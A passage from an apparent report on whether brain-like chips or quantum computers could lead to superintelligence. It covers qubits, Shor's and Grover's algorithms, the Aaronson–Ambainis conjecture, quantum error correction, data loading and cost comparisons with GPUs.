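| 10^12 | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.0001 joules | 1 joule |
| 10^15 | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 0.001 joules | 1,000 joules |
| 10^18 | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 0.01 joules | 1 million joules |

The energy for the glass grows slowly because most of it goes into creating and detecting the light at the two ends, which grow much more slowly than the volume. No such device exists. According to the paper, its figures for the surrounding electronics may be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and the light may fade in the longer tubes. The paper also considers fixed crossbars of resistors but leaves them out of its estimates because losses in the wires would probably dominate at large sizes.

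A fixed network can't learn or receive a correction. Each new model requires making a new chip, which Wright and colleagues think could happen about once a year. That is a serious drawback while software improves so quickly. If prices fall at the yearly rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, a tenfold advantage like the HC1's could disappear in a year or so. A factory can make any number of identical digital chips, but they can't pool learning. A small programmable part would allow some adjustment, but the original model would still need training on ordinary hardware.

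An ASI that ran on fixed chips would therefore have to keep anything new it learned in separate memory. This might be enough for work that relies on established skills. Fixed chips would be a poor fit for a machine meant to redesign itself, since every redesign would require manufacturing new chips.

### What cheaper hardware would be worth

The case for neuromorphic computers is that they could cut electricity costs. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 300,000 brain-equivalents on ordinary chips would use $390 million of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware as efficient as the brain would save nearly all of that, or about $1.9 billion over five years. This is an eighth of the $15 billion that the ordinary data centre costs to build, so a neuromorphic machine would be worth buying only if it cost no more than about $17 billion. To meet that price, it would have to store synapses far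 more densely than Hala Point, which spreads its synapses across 1,152 chips.

If matching one human brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, running 300,000 such minds on ordinary chips would need 45 gigawatts, and finding that much electricity could take many years. How soon anyone could run a machine that size might then depend on chips with brain-like efficiency. If matching a brain takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, ordinary chips are already more efficient than the brain, so brain-like efficiency would save no electricity.

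## Quantum computers and the claim that they lead to superintelligence

A quantum computer can solve some problems in far fewer steps than any known method on ordinary chips, and some writers expect this advantage to help produce superintelligence. It could help only if a superintelligence needs to solve such problems.

### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of information in a quantum computer, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, describe the superposition. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The chance of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Any quantum system with two distinct states, such as an atom with two energy levels, can serve as a qubit.

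Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One common operation turns a qubit that is 0 into a combination with amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 for 1. The same operation turns a qubit that is 1 into a combination with amplitudes of 0.71 and −0.71. Someone who starts with 0, applies the operation once and measures the qubit will see 0 or 1 with equal chance, as with a coin toss. But if they apply it twice before measuring, the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The two routes to 0 each have an amplitude of 0.5, which add up to 1, so the result is always 0, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first. Physicists call this adding and cancelling of amplitudes interference.

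Describing n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. For 300 qubits, that is about 2×10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a single operation can change all of them. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once comes from this. But Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits of information from n qubits. If a computer evaluates a formula for every input in superposition, measuring it gives one random input and its result, which an ordinary computer could produce by picking an input at random. To be useful, a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement.

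Grabowska and Gunia argue from Holevo's result that having 2^n amplitudes is no reason to expect quantum computers to solve every hard problem efficiently. They also reject the idea that a single qubit could store infinite information, because a finite space can hold only a finite amount.

### Factoring, simulation and search

The best-known large speed-up is for factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm turns this into a search for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, the successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively.

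For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long to list. Shor's algorithm puts a huge range of powers into superposition, computes the remainders, and uses interference to cancel nearly everything that doesn't fit the length of the cycle. A few runs reveal that length. According to *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on an ordinary supercomputer but only hours on a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly, but people have looked for a fast method for about fifty years without finding one.

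Quantum computers also have a very large advantage in simulating quantum systems. An exact description of 100 interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^100 amplitudes, or about 10^30, but a quantum computer can represent the particles with 100 qubits. Spiropulu and Neven compare such a machine to a laboratory that scientists can program. It could, for example, produce data about the plasma in fusion fuel, where real experiments last a few billionths of a second or less. Ordinary AI models could then learn from the data. The advantage is smaller for some static properties of molecules, which ordinary computers can already approximate well.

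The gain is much smaller for searching without any clues. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm starts by giving every possibility the same amplitude. In each round it flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. With four possibilities, each amplitude starts at 0.5. Flipping the right one to −0.5 makes the average 0.25. The reflection moves each amplitude to the opposite side of the average, so the three wrong ones go from 0.5 to 0 and the right one goes from −0.5 to 1. One round is then enough. For N possibilities, it takes about 0.79 × √N rounds:

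| Possibilities | Average checks, ordinary computer | Rounds, Grover's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 500,000 | 785 |
| 10^12 | 500 billion | 785,000 |
| 10^30 | 5×10^29 | 8×10^14 |

Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up. The saving is large for big searches, but the work still grows exponentially with the length of the strings being searched. Adding 20 bits multiplies the number of checks on an ordinary computer by about a million, and the number of rounds with Grover's algorithm by about a thousand. As Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, computer scientists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better on this problem. Each quantum step is also slow, so the saving appears only in very long searches.

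Optimisation, which means finding the best of many possible solutions, falls in between. Spiropulu and Neven report that quantum computers can reach a solution of a given quality in quadratically fewer steps for many problems and exponentially fewer for some. They add that gains beyond quadratic are established only for very specific problems.

### Why large speed-ups need structure

Shor's algorithm works because the remainders repeat, whereas Grover's has no pattern to use. Computer scientists study this difference by counting how many times an algorithm has to look at its input, ignoring the work it does between looks. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* describes a 1998 result about yes-or-no problems in which any input is allowed. If a quantum algorithm needs T looks, an ordinary one needs at most about T^6. Grover's algorithm has a gap of T^2, and researchers later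 found a problem with a gap of T^4.

That result doesn't apply to Shor's problem, because Shor's input is guaranteed to repeat at regular intervals, which almost no long list of numbers does. Aaronson and Ambainis (2014), in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, studied whether an exponential speedup always requires such a rare kind of input. They gave a partial answer, for problems that have enough possible outputs and don't change when the inputs and outputs are relabeled, such as finding two equal entries in a list. For these problems, a quantum algorithm needs at least the seventh root of the number of looks at the input that an ordinary algorithm needs.

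They also examined a broader conjecture, that an ordinary algorithm can closely estimate how likely a quantum algorithm is to answer yes, on nearly all inputs, without exponentially more looks. The route to a proof had three steps:

1. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after T looks is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T.
2. If that probability varies much from one input to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.
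3. An ordinary algorithm can therefore look at the most influential bit, fix its value, and repeat until the probability hardly varies.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, the claim about an influential bit, had no general proof until November 2026. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, showed that some bit always has an influence of at least (v/d)^7, where v is the variance of the probability across inputs, d is the degree of the polynomial, and influence is the average squared change when that bit flips. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree rose.

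Turturean worked at the company Physical Superintelligence, where instances of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for the proof and checked one another's work. On the third day they completed a proof with an exponent of 22, which they later improved to 11 and then 7. The proof checker Lean verified each version.

The result puts a ceiling on the work an ordinary algorithm needs:

looks = (4T)^8 ÷ (ε^14 × δ^8)

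where ε is the error allowed in the estimate and δ is the share of inputs on which it may fail. For a quantum algorithm that makes ten looks, with both tolerances at 0.1, this comes to about 7×10^34. The number is useless in practice, but it grows slowly compared with an exponential. Doubling T raises it 256-fold, whereas under an exponential gap every extra look could double the ordinary algorithm's work.

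Four days after Turturean posted the proof, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on the problem for four months with ChatGPT's help and lacked one inequality, which they found in Turturean's work. Their proof gives a much lower maximum than Turturean's for the number of looks at the input that an ordinary algorithm needs to match a quantum one. If a yes-or-no problem is defined for a tenth of all inputs, and the ordinary algorithm has to be right on 90% of those, it needs at most around 10^10 looks to match ten quantum ones, up to a constant factor.

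This theorem does not apply to factoring because factoring's inputs are so rare. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a problem that asks for a solution instead, and on which a quantum computer has an exponential advantage even though the input is completely random. The theorem also counts how many times a computer looks at its input, not how long it runs. Researchers understand these counts much better than they understand actual quantum programs. Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, calls knowledge about the programs "radically incomplete".

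### From faster computers to superintelligence

Grabowska and Gunia trace the link between quantum computing and superintelligence to Nick Bostrom's 1998 essay, but Bostrom said very little about it. In a note on how computers might keep improving, he wrote that in the longer term "we also have to consider molecular nanotechnology and maybe quantum computing." His forecast of when hardware would match the brain relied on ordinary processors.

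Later writers were more enthusiastic. According to Grabowska and Gunia, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2013 that the singularity, a point at which technology changes human life beyond prediction, would involve many technologies, including quantum computing. They also list the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy among those who have predicted that quantum computers will speed up its arrival. Neither position, as they describe it, implies that quantum computers alone would bring about the singularity.

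The stronger argument that they set out to refute has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A large enough increase in computing power brings superintelligence.
2. Quantum computers provide a vast increase in computing power.
3. Quantum computers will therefore bring superintelligence.

The claim that more computing power is enough for superintelligence is doubtful even for ordinary chips. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can say how extra computing power will translate into ability. If returns diminish, exponentially more computation might bring only steady gains. Quantum computers do not provide vastly more power for every problem, because the size of the gain depends on the problem. For example, a quantum computer that factors numbers a trillion times faster than an ordinary one may be no faster at translating a legal contract.

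Spiropulu and Neven offer a better argument for quantum AI. Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech, and Neven founded and runs Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has an interest in the answer. They reason that the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. If two AI systems are otherwise equal, the one that can also use a quantum computer is more valuable. They predict that AI will have become quantum AI by its hundredth anniversary, which is in the 2050s if counted from the Dartmouth workshop.

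This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to use quantum computers for chemistry, physics and some optimisation, if they become cheap enough. It doesn't show that building a superintelligence requires them. Scientists use particle accelerators for experiments that no other machine can perform, but their intelligence doesn't come from the accelerators.

### Grabowska and Gunia's rebuttal

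Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum computers would have to cross two barriers to bring about the singularity. The first separates problems that a computer can solve from those that no program can solve, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop. This is the problem that makes AIXI incomputable, and solving a problem like it is called hypercomputation. The second barrier separates problems that computers can solve efficiently from those where the work grows exponentially.

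The case against hypercomputation is strong. Proposals for it usually need something infinite, such as infinitely precise measurements or infinitely many steps in a finite time, and limits on how much information a region of space can hold rule this out. An ordinary computer can also simulate any quantum computer by keeping track of its amplitudes, so a quantum computer can't solve anything that an ordinary one couldn't solve with enough time and memory. The simulation quickly becomes impractical as qubits are added, because each one doubles the memory needed. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the state of 50 qubits would fill the memory of 225,000 H100 GPUs, and 60 qubits would take 230 million.

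But superintelligence doesn't require hypercomputation, and Grabowska and Gunia acknowledge that researchers who discuss superintelligence usually don't mention it. No known human ability depends on solving an uncomputable problem. People, like computers, can't tell in general whether a program will stop. For example, a program that looks for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false, so mathematicians don't know whether it will stop until they settle the conjecture. If brains compute only what ordinary computers can, a machine could surpass them by being faster or better programmed.

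Genewein and colleagues' criterion requires a machine to beat ten years of expert work in at most one year, so speed alone can decide whether a machine meets it. If two machines could compute the same things but one took a year and the other a century, only the first would qualify. A quantum speed-up could therefore matter a great deal even without hypercomputation.

Grabowska and Gunia sometimes treat problems that are impractically slow to solve as impossible to solve. They write that factoring was "impossible to solve in finite time on any machine" before Shor. Any computer can factor a number by trying every possible divisor, although for a large number this would take far longer than the age of the universe. They also conclude that quantum supremacy does not appear feasible, because they think it involves crossing the barrier of computability. The term usually means performing some task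 that is impractical for ordinary computers, and Neven's team at Google reports having done that.

Their argument about efficiency is more relevant. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that quantum computers can't efficiently solve NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. These include many scheduling and planning problems. Quantum computers are therefore unlikely to be all-powerful planners, but this doesn't rule out superintelligence, because human experts can't solve the worst cases either and rely on good approximations.

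Quantum computers might also improve existing AI methods. In reinforcement learning, several studies found a quadratic speed-up in a program's decisions. But the program still has to wait for its surroundings to respond. If it spends 90% of its training time waiting, even instant decisions would speed up training by only 11%. Waiting would matter less for a program that spends most of its training time computing, or for one trained in a simulation that could itself run on a quantum computer.

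Grabowska and Gunia make a similar point about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another's probabilities. A quantum state can represent these probabilities naturally, but drawing conclusions from a large network remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, which show that no learning method does well on every class of problem. These theorems don't rule out superintelligence, because the same limit applies to human brains and a machine only needs to do well on real-world problems.

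The argument for quantum superintelligence lacks evidence that learning, planning or research is among the problems with large quantum gains. Spiropulu and Neven describe quantum versions of most machine-learning methods, but when they ask whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice, they answer, "We don't know yet." Machine learning advances largely by trial and error, and existing quantum computers are too small for useful trials. Nobody has shown that the structure in language and images is the kind that quantum algorithms can exploit. Meanwhile, AI systems on ordinary chips keep improving, and one found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

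### Do minds depend on quantum effects?

Quantum computers would matter more if human thought itself depended on quantum effects. The mathematician Roger Penrose argued that it does, starting from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that in any consistent set of formal rules that includes arithmetic, some true statement has no proof. Penrose argued that people can see that such a statement is true, so human understanding can't consist of following rules, and no computer program can reproduce it. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and people often can't be sure of that. People also hold contradictory beliefs, so there is little reason to think their reasoning is consistent.

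In the 1990s Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, proposed Orchestrated Objective Reduction, in which quantum states build up and collapse inside microtubules, protein tubes that help to give cells their shape. The states would collapse in a way that no computer could calculate, following a theory of quantum gravity that physicists have yet to discover. Each collapse would produce a moment of consciousness.

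The main objection is that the brain is warm and wet. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy a superposition, a process called decoherence, which is why most quantum computers need extreme cold or a near-perfect vacuum. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to act, ten billion times longer than the upper figure. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different mechanism from theirs, and that a corrected calculation gave 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. That is still too short, so they also suggested ways the cell might shield its microtubules.

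Human abilities don't suggest that the brain uses quantum computing either. Grabowska and Gunia repeat Scott Aaronson's observation that people are bad at the tasks quantum computers excel at, such as factoring. Some psychologists have found that the mathematics of quantum probability fits people's irrational choices in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but ordinary processes can produce the same patterns. In 1998 Bostrom called the idea of quantum thinking in microtubules "implausible" and left it out of his estimates.

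The experiments so far mostly concern anaesthetics. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that the gas acts partly on microtubules, but the action could be ordinary chemistry. A more informative test uses xenon, an anaesthetic gas whose isotopes have nearly identical chemistry but different nuclei. Spiropulu and Neven report early, unpublished data in which some isotopes are stronger anaesthetics than others. If other laboratories confirm this, it would be evidence that a quantum property of the nucleus affects how the gas works, but it would not show that neurons perform quantum computations.

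Neven has also proposed a theory in which a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a quantum system enters a superposition. The proposed test, linking a person's brain to a quantum computer to see whether the person's experience expands, is far beyond present technology. Even if the theory were right, it would be about what a machine experiences, while this report defines superintelligence by what a machine can do. Today's AI systems already do a wide range of intellectual work on ordinary chips.

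Penrose and Hameroff's theory would weaken the case for quantum computers as a route to superintelligence. An ordinary computer can, given enough time, calculate everything that a quantum computer can. If human thought depended on a process that no ordinary computer could calculate, a quantum computer couldn't reproduce it either, and engineers would need a machine based on the undiscovered physics that the theory proposes.

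## What machine learning would cost on a quantum computer

A quantum computer can need far fewer steps than an ordinary chip and still take longer, because each step is slower. Each step also needs more hardware, and most of the extra time and hardware goes to preventing errors. Training or running an AI model on a quantum computer also requires loading the data and reading out the answers, which can take up all the time the algorithm saves.

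### Why one reliable qubit takes many

Heat, vibration and stray fields disturb qubits. On current machines, an operation on two qubits fails about once in every 100 to 1,000 attempts. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes hundreds of millions of operations, so a machine without error correction would produce meaningless output.

Ordinary computers protect data by storing copies, but under quantum mechanics an unknown qubit cannot be copied, and measuring it destroys the superposition. Engineers instead spread one logical qubit over a group of physical qubits. Helper qubits repeatedly check small parts of the group, for example whether they contain an even or an odd number of 1s. These checks show where an error probably happened without revealing the stored value, and an ordinary program called a decoder works out the correction.

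More physical qubits also mean more places for errors to occur, so the method works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold:

logical error rate ∝ (physical error rate ÷ threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Here d is the distance of the code, which can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at once. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, raising d by 2 makes the logical qubit ten times more reliable. Above the threshold, using a larger group of physical qubits makes the logical qubit less reliable.

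*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many physical qubits the surface code, the leading code for superconducting machines, needs for each logical qubit. The number is about (2d − 1)², where d is the code distance. With a threshold of 1%, a physical error rate of 0.1% and a target of one logical error in 10^18 operations, d is about 32, so each logical qubit needs about 4,000 physical qubits. Lowering the physical error rate to 0.01% cuts that to about 900.

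Logical operations are also slow. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, which makes it the quantum counterpart of the AND operation in ordinary chips. On a surface code of distance d, it takes about 5.5 × d rounds of checks, or roughly 180 at distance 32.

Some operations also need a specially prepared qubit called a magic state. Without these operations, an ordinary computer could simulate the whole program efficiently. *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025) reports magic states made on a Google machine with an error of about one in 10,000, a 40-fold improvement. The team discarded 92% of its attempts, so each usable state took about 12 tries.

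### The machines of late 2026

Google and IBM make qubits from superconducting circuits, which are fast but interact only with their neighbours. Quantinuum uses charged barium atoms (ions), which are slower but make fewer errors, and its machine can move any two of them together.

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reported the lowest error rates so far, on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios. A logical qubit that used 13 physical qubits, including helpers, failed about once in 1,800 rounds of checks, one that used 37 failed once in 26,000, and one that used 73 failed about once in 200,000. The last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so it could be off by a factor of two. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* puts Google's Willow chip at 772 failures per million rounds in comparable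 tests, about 150 times the rate of the 73-qubit version on Helios.

Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 ions or 900,000 superconducting qubits, according to UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record*. The company builds only ion-based computers, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison.

Researchers can fit more logical qubits on the same machine if they accept weaker protection. Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, stored 48 logical qubits in 80 of Helios's ions and used the other 18 as helpers. They saw no logical errors in thousands of runs, but they had to discard runs in which the checks found an uncorrectable error. Each round kept 62% of runs, and at that rate fewer than 1% would remain after ten rounds.

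Superconducting machines are at an earlier stage. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reported failure rates of about 3% and 4% per round for operations between two small logical qubits. A month later, *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) described several kinds of logical gate performed on a 107-qubit machine without discarding any runs.

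Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, compared machines by running random programs of increasing size and recording the largest that each could run to a fixed standard of accuracy. They also converted two useful problems into the same units: factoring a 2,048-bit number in five days, and calculating an energy level of FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia.

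| Machine or problem | Largest program, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, 105 qubits | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston, 156 qubits | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios, 98 qubits | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error-corrected logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for factoring | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco | 340 million | 800 |

Quantum computers are already fast enough, or nearly so, but the programs they can run are about 100,000 times too short. Error correction made Helios perform worse on this test because the simple code that Proctor and colleagues chose added more work than it saved. Larger machines should benefit from error correction, since without it a program can't run much more than half as many operations as the error rate allows. Companies plan to have useful machines in the early 2030s. At the current rate of progress, such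 machines would arrive between 2050 and 2070, so meeting those plans would require progress to become about four times as fast.

IBM's current chip, Nighthawk r2, can run a short program up to 100,000 times per second on 120 qubits. According to IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026), IBM plans a 520-qubit successor and intends to link two of them in 2027.

### How large a problem has to be

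Gundlach and colleagues asked what one dollar buys on each kind of computer. IBM charged about $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit machine. Such a machine does about two million operations per second, and error correction would make it about 100 times slower, so a dollar buys around 10^4 logical operations, or 10^5 if several qubits work at once. An H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, and a dollar buys about 10^18 operations. The quantum computer therefore has a handicap of 10^13, which they split into three factors:

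10^3 (slower gates) × 10^2 (error correction) × 10^8 (parallel work per dollar) = 10^13

Grover's search algorithm needs about √N steps where an ordinary computer needs N. The two cost the same when

10^13 × √N = N, so √N = 10^13 and N = 10^26

At that size, either computer would cost about $100 million. The quantum computer would also take about 16 years, because the steps of Grover's algorithm have to run in order and it does only 20,000 logical operations per second. The ordinary search could run in parallel on thousands of H100s.

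The estimate favors the quantum computer in two ways. A 27-qubit machine is far too small to hold even one well-protected logical qubit, so a machine that could do this work would cost much more. The estimate also counts one quantum gate as one FLOP, although a FLOP does far more work.

Each factor could shrink. Superconducting gates have been getting faster, and computers that use light might be faster still, though they are less developed. Trapped-ion qubits have the lowest error rates but are much slower than superconducting qubits.

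Error correction needs fewer physical qubits per logical qubit as physical errors become rarer. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, reducing that number from 4,000 to 900 would let the same machine do about nine times as many logical operations per second. Removing the overhead altogether would gain a factor of 100.

The last factor, 10^8, comes mostly from price and chip design. An H100 completes about 540,000 operations per clock tick, and a second on the quantum machine costs about 1,900 times as much as a second on an H100. Multiplying these figures and dividing by ten for the quantum computer's own parallel work gives 10^8. Mass production could make quantum computers cheaper, although superconducting ones have to run within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. Graphics chips are also getting cheaper, which increases the quantum computer's disadvantage.

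Suppose that gates become ten times faster, error correction ten times cheaper, and parallel work per dollar improves 1,000-fold, all relative to graphics chips. The handicap falls to 10^8, and the break-even size falls to 10^16 steps, which an H100 can do in ten seconds for about a cent. On a search with 10^26 possibilities, the quantum computer would then be 100,000 times cheaper. The same sum for other kinds of speed-up, ignoring constant factors, gives:

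| Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even at a handicap of 10^13 | Break-even at 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | √N (search) | N = 10^26 | N = 10^16 |
| N | N^(1/4) | N = 2×10^17 | N = 5×10^10 |
| N³ | N² (multiplying two N × N matrices) | N = 10^13 | N = 10^8 |
| N | log N (exponential speed-up) | N = 5×10^14 | N = 3×10^9 |

The matrices in the largest version of Llama 3 are only about 16,000 numbers wide. That is thousands of times too small for a quantum computer to multiply them faster than AI chips do, even at the lower estimate of how much slower its operations are.

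A quantum speed-up for attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones, would not help either. A quantum algorithm could reduce the work for N tokens from about N² to N^1.5 if each token depends on only a few of the others. For a million tokens, that would cut the work by a factor of 1,000, far too little to offset a disadvantage of 10^13 or even 10^8.

Grover's algorithm could search for the best training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Even allowing for future improvements in hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer would break even with ordinary computers at about 10^24 combinations. The largest such search they knew of tried several hundred. They note that a quantum computer might also search directly for the best weights in a network whose weights each take one of two values. But 100 such weights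 have about 10^30 possible settings, and ordinary training reaches good weights without trying them all.

An exponential speed-up would outweigh a handicap of 10^8, and nearly outweigh one of 10^13, because training sets for language models already contain around 10^13 tokens. But all the proposals for exponential speed-ups in machine learning come with conditions.

### Getting the data in

Many of these proposals require a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which takes a superposition of addresses and returns a superposition of the items stored there. Reading N items one at a time would take about N steps and eliminate the speed-up.

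The most prominent design stores the items at the ends of a branching tree, and each request passes through one switch per level. With 10^13 items, a request uses only 43 switches. But the tree contains about 10^13 switches in total, and correcting errors in all of them would take about 10^13 operations per request.

Nobody has built a large quantum random-access memory (QRAM). A designer can leave out error correction if the switches rarely fail, which could work for an algorithm that makes few memory requests. Grover's algorithm makes about √N requests to search N items, so the switches would need error rates many orders of magnitude below today's. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew, who suggest that QRAM may be practical only for intermediate sizes, around 2^40 (about 10^12) items.

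The best reply is that a developer would need to load the data only once. Spiropulu and Neven describe an algorithm, which Neven helped to develop, for training very wide neural networks. Ordinary training passes n examples through n weights t times, so it takes about t × n² steps. The quantum version takes n steps to load the data and about log n for each pass:

n + t × log n

With a trillion examples and 100 passes, a quantum computer would need about 10^12 steps instead of 10^26. Even with a handicap of 10^13, it would cost about a tenth as much. The whole saving depends on an error-corrected QRAM this fast, which Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge nobody knows how to build at a reasonable cost.

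Some newer methods avoid QRAM. One, quantum oracle sketching, reads ordinary data piece by piece and slightly rotates a small quantum state for each piece. The computer can then classify data using exponentially less memory than any ordinary method needs. This doesn't save reading time, because the computer still has to read all the data. The memory savings could be valuable, since memory is already the main bottleneck for AI chips. But the proof covers only particular tasks, and nobody has shown that training a language model is one of them.

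### Getting the answer out

Measuring a quantum state gives only a few bits, so a quantum computer has to repeat a calculation about N times to read all N numbers in the answer. Reading a trillion trained weights would take at least a trillion repetitions.

This matters less if the user wants only a small part of the answer. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, may involve millions of examples but produce only a handful of coefficients. Similarly, the algorithm for wide neural networks gives the answer that the trained network would have given to a particular question, without ever producing the weights. Gundlach and colleagues therefore doubt that it counts as training. A company could still sell the answers, but it couldn't copy the model onto ordinary chips, and every answer would need the quantum computer and its QRAM.

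### The fine print of HHL

Much of quantum machine learning builds on HHL, an algorithm for solving linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. Given a matrix A and a list of numbers b, it finds x such that Ax = b. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps to solve for N unknowns, while the number of steps HHL needs grows with log N.

Four conditions have to hold. The computer has to load b quickly, the matrix has to have few nonzero entries per row or some other structure that makes it easy to handle, and the user has to need only a summary of x. The matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any list of numbers, also has to be small. When it is large, tiny errors in b can cause big errors in x.

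Whether HHL is worth using can depend on the condition number of the linear system. For a system with a trillion unknowns, ten nonzero entries per row and a condition number of 100, improved versions of HHL need roughly log₂ N × 10 × 100, or 40,000 steps, ignoring constants, where N is the number of unknowns. A good method on an ordinary computer needs about 10^14. If a quantum step costs 10^13 times as much as an ordinary step, the ordinary computer is 4,000 times cheaper. If it costs 10^8 times as much, the quantum computer is 25 times cheaper. With a condition number of a million, the ordinary computer is cheaper in both cases.

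Problems from physics and engineering often meet the conditions. Spiropulu and Neven mention algorithms for waves in solids and stresses in buildings. In these problems, a short formula generates the whole matrix, so the computer has no data to load. Machine learning problems rarely have such formulas. The team that developed the algorithm for wide networks checked that the conditions held for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but Gundlach and colleagues don't know whether they hold for harder data.

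### Barren plateaus

Researchers can build quantum neural networks instead of speeding up ordinary ones. A quantum neural network is a sequence of operations with adjustable angles. An ordinary computer estimates how a small change in each angle would affect the output, then adjusts the angles to reduce the error.

In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues found that the effect of changing an angle becomes almost undetectable in large random circuits. Researchers call this problem a barren plateau because nearly every direction looks flat. The typical effect shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Measuring it takes roughly 2^n runs for n qubits, because the computer has to average many random results. For 50 qubits, that is about 10^15 runs. At IT-Online's figure of 100,000 runs per second for Nighthawk, estimating the effect of a single angle would take more than 300 years.

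Ordinary neural networks once had a similar problem, which engineers solved with better designs and starting weights. Quantum researchers hope to solve theirs by avoiding random circuits, but their task is harder because a quantum computer has to detect very small numbers through repeated measurements, while an ordinary chip can calculate them directly.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which Joseph Bowles and colleagues found little or no advantage for quantum networks over ordinary ones. The tests had to use small networks, so they are only weak evidence about large ones.

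### When ordinary computers catch up

In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that one of the best-known quantum speedups in machine learning wasn't exponential. A quantum algorithm could recommend products to a shopper exponentially faster than known ordinary methods, given a data structure that let it load each customer's ratings quickly. Tang found that an ordinary computer could use the same data structure to sample ratings at random, favoring the strongest preferences. Because customers tend to fall into a few broad types, a small sample is enough to make a good recommendation.

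Other researchers soon extended the idea to some linear equations. It works when a few underlying patterns explain nearly all the data, which is common in machine learning. It doesn't remove HHL's advantage in general, because HHL can solve equations that encode any quantum computation. An ordinary computer that could match HHL in every case could also factor large numbers quickly.

Ordinary computers have also caught up with quantum experiments. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had used 70 logical qubits to complete, in about 15 minutes, a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary machines. The task, producing random samples from a complicated distribution, has no practical use. Researchers then simulated the original circuit in about 159 hours of H100 time, which would cost a few hundred dollars.

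*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised experiment that closes this loophole by connecting the ends of the circuit in a ring. The researchers found no feasible way to simulate it, though they don't rule out a better method. Their machine detected errors without correcting them, and they kept about one run in 2,600.

### What a quantum computer could do for AI

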